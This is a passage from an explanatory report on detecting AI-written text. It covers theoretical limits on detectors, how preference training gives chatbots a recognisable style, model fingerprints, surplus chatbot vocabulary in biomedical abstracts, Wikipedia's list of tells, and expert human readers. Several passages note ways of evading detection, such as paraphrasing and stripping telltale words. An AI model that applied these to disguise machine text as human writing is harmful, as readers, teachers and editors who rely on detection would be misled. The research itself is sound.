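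Suppose 45% of human hotel reviews mention breakfast, 55% of a model's do, and the reviews don't differ in any other way. The distance for one review is 0.1, so a single review is almost useless as evidence of its source. The next table shows what happens when all of an account's reviews come from the same source.

| Reviews from the account | Distance that the formula guarantees | Actual distance in this example |
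|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.10 |
| 25 | none | 0.39 |
| 100 | none | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Silva replies that a detector's advantage grows at most with the square root of the number of texts, so if each text reveals very little, the checker would need an "astronomically large" number. Chakraborty and colleagues agree that the number needed grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one text. In the breakfast example, where δ is 0.1, Silva's limit means that at least 81 reviews are needed to reach a distance of 0.9, while Chakraborty and colleagues' formula guarantees that 600 are enough. The true figure is about 270. If δ were 0.001, the guarantee would take about six million texts, and Silva would be right in practice.

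Chakraborty and colleagues went too far in concluding that detection is "always possible" unless the two distributions are identical, because detection can require six million posts from one account, and that many rarely exist. Their proof also assumes that the best detector reaches the upper bound on AUROC, but the four hotel reviews are a counterexample. This mistake matters little, because the best detector's AUROC still approaches 1 as the distance between the distributions approaches 1.

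Their experiments are better evidence that detection improves with more text than of how much it improves. They took 500 news articles and 500 encyclopedia passages, and had GPT-2 continue the opening of each. A simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 when it judged one text at a time, and 0.97 when it judged two from the same source. That gain is larger than the extra text alone should produce. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81. Pairing texts also creates many more training examples, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

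In another test, they estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The 0.97 figure is probably too high. In a sample of a few hundred passages, most six-word sequences appear only once, so even two sets of human articles would seem to have little in common.

In practice, longer passages were easier to detect. OpenAI's older detectors, released for GPT-2, and the public tool ZeroGPT were tested on text from newer models, including GPT-3.5. Their AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Running the text through a paraphrasing program lowered the scores, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

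### Sentences in one document

A teacher with one essay has many sentences to judge, but they all share a writer, a topic and a set of habits. If a student likes a certain phrase, its tenth appearance is weaker evidence than its first, because the earlier ones already showed that the student likes it.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the correlation between any two sentences is r, n sentences carry about as much information about an average rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, a 40-sentence essay carries as much information as about 14 independent sentences, and no essay, however long, carries more than 20 would. This limit applies to each property separately, so a detector that measures many different properties can collect more evidence from the same essay.

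Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent sentences by assuming that a document splits into topics and that sentences depend on each other only within a topic. They measured this dependence with a number ρ, which is 0 for independent sentences and 1 when earlier sentences fully determine what to expect next. For a distance of 0.1 per sentence and topics of five sentences each, a ρ of 0.03 raises the number of sentences needed for a total distance of 0.9 from about 600 to about 2,700. Once ρ passes about 0.06, their inequality gives no guarantee at any length. Treating each topic as one sample restores the guarantee, but the document must then contain 600 topics.

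Evidence also accumulates more slowly when text is partly human-like. In a theorem from *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the effective distance falls from δ to (1 − α)δ when a share α of the text is human-like. If half of the text is human-like, the same guarantee takes four times as many samples.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real detectors need far less text. The distance of 0.1 per sentence is an assumption, and much of the evidence in an essay, such as the way its paragraphs develop, spans multiple sentences. Schnell points out that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, as long as it includes everything in the shorter one. But the detector's errors won't necessarily disappear as the text gets longer, because that depends on how human and machine texts continue to differ.

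### One essay by an unknown student

Sadasivan and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues treated human text as having a single, known distribution. Schnell rejects that assumption because a mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft produce text with different distributions. Model output also varies with the prompt, version and settings. A general-purpose detector therefore has to separate many kinds of human writing from many kinds of machine writing, and success with one pair doesn't guarantee success with another.

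Garland turns this into a limit on detection that would hold even if models stopped improving. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like a model that their distance from it is only 0.05. A detector's catch rate and false positive rate can differ by no more than this distance, so one that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of these students' own essays. The false positive rate across the whole student body is therefore at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. If the university insists on a false positive rate of 1% or less for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

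The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured how many such students exist. Garland estimates that they make up 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities. The evidence includes a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. But a detector's mistake doesn't prove that an essay was statistically close to AI text, as Garland says later in the paper.

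Epoch AI's test makes the 10% figure unlikely for at least some groups of writers. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages, so its false positive rate on such text is probably below about 0.6%. It also caught every AI passage written from a plain request. Given both results, Garland's formula implies that fewer than 1% of the people who write passages like the human ones are within 0.05 of the models. The share could be higher for student essays, especially short answers to narrow questions, where, as Garland notes, both people and models have less room to vary.

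### How the claim changed, and who still makes it

Sadasivan and colleagues revised their abstract between 2023 and 2025, bringing it closer to what they had proved. In a revision of the March 2023 version, they still claimed an impossibility result, but they softened "can only" to "may only" in the claim about the best detector. They also limited the claim to an advanced model "seeking to imitate human text", a condition that chatbots don't meet.

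The version published in 2025 has a new subtitle, *Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks*. Its abstract describes "a theoretical framework" that connects the best possible AUROC to total variation distance, but no longer predicts how that distance will change. The group also changed its assessment of existing detectors, which it had called "not reliable in practical scenarios" in March 2023. In 2025 it described them as effective "under their specific settings" and examined how well they withstand attacks.

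The original claim is correct as a conditional. If a model's text is statistically close to the human text it might be confused with, no detector can reliably judge a single passage without help such as a watermark, even with more training data or a better classifier. Schnell sees no contradiction between this claim and the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues, because the claim describes what happens as the two distributions converge, while the reply describes how much a detector can learn while they still differ.

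Some writers still defend the forecast in its strong form. Ganie calls successful detection "a transient phenomenon" that will end when models approximate human text well enough, and compares the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know a particle's position and momentum together. Ganie argues that, similarly, the more natural a text is, the less certain anyone can be about who wrote it. But Ganie proposes this limit only by analogy, without a mathematical derivation like the one behind Heisenberg's principle, and gives no measured value for it.

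Others make narrower claims about practice. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (October 2025 version) says that accurate detection is not possible "in many practical cases" and that future models may write text nearly indistinguishable from a person's, though it also notes that different models have recognisable styles of their own. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can We Still Detect AI Generated Content*, Qi Long of the University of Pennsylvania makes a case for watermarks, saying that models mimic human writing so well that "traditional tools just can't keep up".

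Silva gives the most complete recent defence of this argument. The defence rests on an "empirically supported assumption of distributional convergence", and the support is measurements of how prediction loss falls as models grow. Showing that chatbots are converging on human writing would require evidence that the best detectors, retrained for each new generation, catch a shrinking share of chatbot text at a fixed false positive rate. Silva presents no such evidence. The essay's practical examples include ZeroGPT classifying 96.21% of the US Constitution as AI-written and the failure of the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

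## Why language models kept a recognisable style

Chatbots kept a recognisable style mainly because developers train them to write answers that people approve of, which is different from imitating human writing. If one human answer in a hundred begins with "Great question", a model that imitates people well will use that opening equally often. A model trained for approval will use it more often if raters like it, and a fairly mild preference can put it at the start of a third of all answers.

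### Training for approval

Preference learning usually has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a request x. Under the usual formula, raters pick the answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time.
3. The developer adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model and the original.

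At the best possible trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to be the same for every answer, where π_ref is the original model's probability for the answer and π* is the probability after training. Solving for π* gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

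Suppose the original model uses a phrasing with probability 0.01, and that phrasing scores one point higher than the alternatives. With β = 0.25, its weight grows by a factor of exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, to 0.546. The alternatives keep their weight of 0.99, so the phrasing's new probability is 0.546/(0.546 + 0.99), or about 0.36. The next table gives the results for a weaker preference and for other values of β.

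| Raters who prefer the phrasing | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 5% | 37% |
| 73% | 2.7% | 36% | 99.6% |

Real training moves models toward this result without fully reaching it. Raters also judge one request at a time, so they have no reason to mark a phrase down for appearing in a third of the model's other answers.

In principle, a post-trained model can still write anything the original could. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the original model could produce it. But the probability can become so small that the answer hardly ever appears. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call this loss of variety a natural consequence of optimising the objective correctly. *Diverse Preference Learning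 for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes it to the penalty, which combines a reward for variety with a reward for staying close to wording that was likely under the original model. It proposes weighting the two separately so that developers can give variety more weight.

### The pull of familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the more predictable wording, as measured by a base model, tended to be rated more helpful. Correctness is only one part of quality, so some of this preference may have been for clearer writing.

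*Verbalized Sampling* adds this preference to the formula by including α log π_ref(y|x) in the reward, where α is the strength of the raters' bias. For answers of equal quality, the result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, γ is 3, so training cubes each probability and rescales. Here is what that does to three equally good ways of opening a letter:

| Opening | Before | After |
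|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for your letter" | 50% | 78% |
| "It was good to hear from you" | 30% | 17% |
| "Your letter arrived today" | 20% | 5% |

All three openings are ordinary, and the one the model uses most is also the one people use most. If people use them at the rates in the "before" column, the total variation distance is 0.28 for this choice alone, and a whole letter involves many such choices. A model can therefore become easier to detect by using the most typical human wording too consistently.

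In the paper's example, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Post-training therefore hadn't erased the variety, but ordinary requests rarely brought it out.

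Some habits have causes other than a preference for familiar wording. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, and had to specifically instruct its latest model to stop.

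### The same model before and after post-training

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared how often detectors flag a model's text before and after post-training. They had both versions of each model continue the same openings from human-written news articles, essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, and filtered out base-model text that had broken down.

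| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, when models continued a single human-written sentence. The detector Pangram gave text from the base version of Llama 3 8B an average 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for text from the post-trained version. GPTZero's averages were 96.7% and 30.3%.

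These results don't establish how human the base models' text is, because a detector trained to recognise chatbot text may miss other machine text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a small test of a detector whose training data included base-model text. The detector was 97.33% accurate on the base model and 100% accurate on some post-trained versions. Base-model text evidently has detectable features of its own, which commercial detectors mostly miss.

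But base models' text is also closer to human writing on measures that don't involve a detector. Anand and colleagues looked for runs of words that also occur in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the matching runs were longest in the human texts, shorter in the base models' and shortest in the post-trained models'. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared many features of style, and a base model, Llama 3.1, matched human English best overall.

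Other parts of post-training, besides training for approval, also narrow a model's output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model from every stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to the same request at each stage and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives average changes over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

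| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference learning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Olmo lost the most variety when it was trained to imitate example answers, most of which other AI models had written. The reasoning version, whose examples came from only two models, lost the most at this stage. The models that wrote the examples had been through post-training themselves, so Olmo may have inherited some effects of approval before its own preference learning began. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without the imitation and preference learning stages, preserved 93% of the variety.

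The results for short stories suggest why developers accept the loss of variety. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the number of effectively different ones fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the post-trained versions. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time.

### How similar the answers are

When a model's writing varies little, it is easier to detect, even if a person could have written any one of its texts. Suppose all of a model's essays share a combination of features that occurs in only 2% of human essays. A detector that flags this combination would catch all of the model's essays and wrongly flag 2% of human ones.

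The best-known evidence of narrow output is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

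*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The main problem is that nobody gave the same requests to people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but many people would probably choose a river too.

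A task with a known right answer avoids this problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when asked to choose evenly at random from a set. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the people they are meant to match.

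### One very prolific author

A chatbot answers millions of people with the same learned probabilities, so its output resembles the work of one prolific author. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) makes this argument, describing even the most advanced model as "still a single author making decisions". Pangram sells a detector and so has an interest in this conclusion, but independent work supports much of it.

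Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the evidence was in how often each chatbot used particular words, since shuffling the words of an answer barely lowered the accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

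These fingerprints come from the model more than from the way it picks tokens. When the same model wrote text using different sampling methods, a classifier could barely tell the methods apart. Post-training seems to make the fingerprints clearer. In a test with four smaller models, the classifier correctly identified which model wrote a text 96.3% of the time for the post-trained versions and 87.3% for the base versions. That comparison is rough because the two groups received different prompts.

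Models can give similar answers and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two chatbots may both compare time to a river but word the rest of their answers differently.

A human author leaves a limited body of work, while a detector company can request as many new samples from a chatbot as it can afford. In the test with four models, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 40.3% of the time after training on 10 samples, and its accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 samples.

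A consistent style helps a detector only if few people share it. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues in which human writers differed more from each other than from any model, as if each model were an average writer. Detection can still work in that case, because hardly anyone is average in every respect. Imagine 100 independent traits of style, each varying among people with a standard deviation of 1. Two random writers are about 14 units apart (√200), and each is about 10 units from the average (√100). A model exactly at the average is closer to most people than they are to each other, but only about one person in 500 is within 8 units of it, so a detector can look for texts that are unusually close to average.

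Pangram goes too far in calling the idea of a shrinking statistical distance "a mischaracterization of what detection does". That distance limits every detector, and Pangram's detector works on chatbot text because the distance is large. The comparison with an author also works best for a model's default style. A user can ask for a different style, and a developer could train a model to vary its habits from one answer to the next as much as people do.

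### What buyers pay for

Developers have had little commercial reason to make their models' prose indistinguishable from human writing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for multi-day projects and expert-level research, and Claude Opus 5.5 for programming and office work. A buyer who wants working software has no reason to pay more for prose that could pass as human. Users' votes can also reward a machine-like layout. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that votes on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, strongly favour headings, lists and bold text.

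Companies adjust a chatbot's style when users complain. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier, with small compliments, after users called it cold, according to Ensonhaber's *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak* (2026), a Turkish news report. Such a change may only replace one recognisable style with another.

Copyright gives companies a reason to keep a model's own style. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, reports that by July 2026 ChatGPT was refusing to write in the exact style of a famous author such as Stephen King, and was instead offering a piece with similar broad qualities in its own voice. OpenAI was defending several copyright lawsuits at the time. The refusal removes one simple way to get ChatGPT to drop its usual style, though other ways of disguising text remain.

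### How laboratories changed their models' style

The LessWrong participant who expected in 2025 that detection would become much harder had assumed that companies would start fixing their models' prose, and by late 2026 they clearly had. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. The average strength of 11 well-known tells had fallen by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. But the study found nearly 13,000 other tells, 65% of which were specific to one family. GPT-6 Astra had slightly more tells than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of them.

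Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days later, and Graphite's update to *AI Tells* (2026) compares it with Opus 5. Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer em dashes, putting it well below the human rate. Its overall word use was also closer to human writing, with its score on Graphite's measure of divergence falling from 0.064 to 0.052 (Franzen, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, 2026). Even so, the number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. Some habits faded but others grew, and the phrase "can help you" became eight times as common.

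Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, changed similarly. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on 900 questions. Answers were 43% shorter than the previous version's, and em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers. But the new version had only an estimated 25% chance of winning a comparison for natural expression.

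A single stylistic habit is easy to change, and post-training can remove habits as well as create them. In a very small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained version wrote none in about 9,200. Removing a well-known sign of AI writing mainly affects readers who rely on it, because a trained detector can use thousands of other signs and learn new ones from the new model's output.

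In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram caught every passage that then-current models wrote from a plain request, despite the changes in their style up to that point. The test came before Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Graphite's word counts can't show whether detectors now miss more text from those models.

### Whether detectors simply improved faster

A rival explanation is that models did come closer to human writing, as the forecast expected, but detectors improved even faster. Sun and colleagues showed that detectors did improve by running classifiers built on older and newer language technology on the same texts. Accuracy rose from 69.8% with a 2018 system to 87.3% with a 2024 one on text by base models, and from 90.8% to 97.1% on text by chatbots. Since the texts were the same, all of the gain came from the classifiers.

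Some models, such as Opus 5.5, have also moved towards human writing. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* expects the gap to keep narrowing, partly because people pick up habits from the models they use, but not to close.

But better detectors can't explain the difference between base and post-trained text in the experiments by Anand and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, because each detector judged both kinds. Models also haven't moved consistently towards human writing. On Graphite's measure, GPT-6 Astra's word use was 8% further from human writing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and further than the much older GPT-4.1's. Post-training therefore better explains why ordinary chatbot text stayed recognisable, while better software is part of the reason detectors now catch so much more of it. For Claude's recent models, though, better detectors may be part of the reason the text stayed recognisable.

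Silva's essay lacks results from detectors retrained for each generation of chatbots. Such results could also distinguish between these two explanations if the detector designs stayed the same. In the invented results below, every detector has the same false positive rate.

| Detector design | Catches of 2023 chatbots | Catches of 2026 chatbots if the style stayed as distinct | Catches of 2026 chatbots if they came closer to people |
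|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| From 2026 | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Detection improves between 2023 and 2026 under either explanation, from 70% to 99% under one and to 95% under the other. The older detector design is more informative, because its catch rate falls only if the models' writing became more like people's. A design that catches nearly everything could miss that change, so the test should include short passages that even good detectors sometimes get wrong. The prompts, text lengths and amount of training data would have to stay the same. The human texts should all date from before ChatGPT, because people who had since started to write like chatbots could make the models seem more human.

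## Words, constructions and the readers who notice them

A chatbot's *tells* are the words, constructions and habits that are much more common in machine text than in human text. Researchers can measure tells by counting words across millions of published texts, even without knowing which ones came from a chatbot. Judging a single text is harder because people use the same words.

### Surplus words in scientific papers

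The best-known count covers biomedical research. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. They made the same comparison for words in 15.1 million abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers, published between 2010 and 2024:

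1. For each word and each year, compute the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once.
2. Extend the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024. This gives the share to expect if chatbots had never appeared. The researchers left out 2023, because ChatGPT could already have affected it.
3. Subtract the expected share from the actual share to get the surplus. For rare words, whose surplus is always small, divide the actual share by the expected share instead.
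4. Treat the surplus as a minimum for the share of abstracts that a language model wrote or edited. If a word appears in 5 more abstracts per 100 than expected, and only language models can explain the increase, then models worked on at least 5 abstracts in every 100.

In 2024, "potential" appeared in 5.2 more abstracts per 100 than expected, and "delves" appeared in 28 times as many as expected. Other words had risen more sharply before. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected rate in 2017, and a few words rose even further during the pandemic, but those words name what the papers are about. The excess words of 2024 were almost all matters of style. Kobak and colleagues counted 379 such words, two-thirds of them verbs. A medical discovery would not explain a sudden rise in words like "underscores" or "showcasing".

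Counting a single word gives a low minimum, because most abstracts that a model has edited don't contain it. The researchers therefore counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. The surplus was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare style words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or more than 200,000 papers a year. The minimum was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and 41% for computational papers from China. Part of that gap may exist because native speakers are better at noticing and deleting a chatbot's odd word choices.

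The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate with a little algebra. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model has processed, h the share of purely human abstracts that contain a word, and m the share of processed abstracts that contain it. Then

observed share = (1 − β)h + βm

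Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (observed share − h)/(1 − h)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple surplus is 17 points, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The minimum comes close to the true share when nearly every processed text contains a word from the set. The researchers therefore tried sets of different sizes and used the one with the highest minimum, after discarding those with too much statistical error. They applied the method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers:

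| Text checked | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% includes papers in which a model only polished a few paragraphs. In samples of equal length, the estimate for December 2025 was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for descriptions of methods.

These estimates assume that human vocabulary would have kept following its 2018–2022 trend for three more years. When the set of words is large, a small error in that assumption can change the estimate a lot. For example, if 98% of papers contain a word from the set and the trend predicts 90%, the formula gives 80%. If people had picked up enough of these words on their own to raise the human figure to 94%, it would give 67%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.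 They also point to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used language models to help with writing.

### The tells of 2026

Volunteer editors at Wikipedia, who remove a lot of undisclosed AI text, keep a public list of what they look for: *Signs of AI writing*, by WikiProject AI Cleanup. It groups overused words by period, with the main OpenAI model of each. These are some of them:

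| Period | Model | Overused words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting |
| Since mid-2026 | GPT-6 | quietly, steady, dependable, matters |

Many signs of AI-generated text are constructions. Chatbots often deny one thing to assert another ("It's not X, it's Y"), and recent models often reverse the order ("Y rather than X"). Chatbots may also avoid a plain "is" or "was", writing that a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space or that a man "ventured into politics as a candidate". They also tend to inflate the importance of their subject. One draft article described an early aircraft engine as little used, then added that it "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering".

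In October 2026, the most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia included leftover formatting code, disclaimers about which sources were available, vague statements that two topics were connected, and stock phrases about how much media coverage a subject had received.

The AI developer Anthropic has acknowledged two of these tells. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026), an article explaining how watermarks differ from detectors, it wrote, without giving figures, that "quietly" appears surprisingly often in AI text, as do sentences of the form "this isn't [X], it's [Y]".

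Wikipedia's list omits any tells its editors overlook, because they draw their examples from text they have already recognised as AI-written. A controlled comparison avoids this problem, and the editors cite one by The Economist for the "not X, but Y" pattern. In a passage quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), the newspaper says it gave four chatbots summaries of its own articles and had them write new versions. It compared 55,940 sentences in all, and also checked the AI text against other news organisations' journalism to avoid mistaking its own quirks for human habits.

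Some of these tells have become more common across the web. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* gives their rates in a sample of 490,000 English-language pages:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not X, but Y" and similar constructions | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
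| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |

The sample mixes human and machine writing, so the increase could come from chatbots, people who have started to write like them, or both. Even after the increase, a "not X, but Y" construction appeared only about once every 4,200 words.

### How people change the tells

Developers change a model's habits when they release a new version, but its users also react to what they read about AI writing. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word use in 1.3 million preprint abstracts. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified "delve", "intricate" and several other words as signs of ChatGPT, and use of those words began to fall almost at once. Chatbots also overuse "significant" and "additionally", but these words look too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and their use continued to rise.

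Geng and Trotta think the decline came from authors who kept using chatbots but started removing the suspicious words. A new model is a less likely cause, because GPT-4o came out only in May. Asking the chatbot to avoid the words also helps. When the two researchers told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used those words less but did not stop.

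People who write without a chatbot are also changing how they write. Klebanov (2025) reports in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak* that people have taken up "delve", "meticulous" and "adept". Others avoid such words for fear of being accused of using AI. "A lot of people don't use 'delve' anymore, nor the em dash", the researcher Brinkmann told the newsletter newrulesmedia. False accusations become more likely when people copy chatbots, but when people avoid chatbots' words, the remaining uses look more suspicious, which is unfair to anyone who simply likes those words. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

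Wikipedia's editors warn that cleaning up only the style of a chatbot's inflated prose could make the problem harder to detect, because such prose often accompanies more serious faults.

### A million texts and one text

A tell such as the word "these" can be strong evidence about a large collection but weak evidence about any single text in it. If models had processed 68% of abstracts by December 2025, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, the equation above implies that "these" appeared in 58% of processed abstracts and 33% of purely human ones.

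If people had written all of a million abstracts, the word would appear in about 330,000 of them, give or take roughly 500 by chance. It actually appears at a rate of 500,000 per million, and chance can't explain the extra 170,000.

For one abstract, the relevant number is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the evidence appears under each explanation. Here it is 0.58/0.33, or about 1.8. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model worked on the abstract, finding "these" should raise that to 64% and not finding it should lower it to 39%, so neither result is conclusive.

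A rare word can be much stronger evidence. In 2024 "delves" appeared at 28 times its expected rate, so if models caused the whole surplus, they had processed about 27 of every 28 abstracts that contained it. But most processed abstracts didn't contain it, and the word soon became so notorious that authors and models stopped using it. The figure is also an average across researchers, so inferring model use from "delves" would be wrong every time for a researcher who had always written it.

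Readers can detect AI text better by combining tells. Wikipedia's editors say one or two words that chatbots overuse may be a coincidence, but an edit that adds many of them is among the strongest signs of AI use. These words tend to appear together in chatbot text, and a person who likes one of them is unlikely to like them all.

### What practised readers can do

The experiment by Russell and colleagues is the best evidence of how well this works. In the first round, the practised readers did far better than the unpractised ones. The five practised readers then judged four more sets of articles, bringing the total to 300. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American. For each of these, a model had written an article of similar length under the same headline and subheading. The readers marked suspicious passages, rated their confidence and explained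 each verdict in a paragraph.

| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a piece written by OpenAI's o1-pro. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram did about as well.

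Voting helped because the readers made different mistakes. Each reader wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human articles on average. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag about one human article in 600. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, which fits that estimate but would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1%.

The readers' explanations show what they noticed:

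| Cue | Share of explanations | Typical observation about AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only… but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes, and little variety |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, with no surprises or humour |
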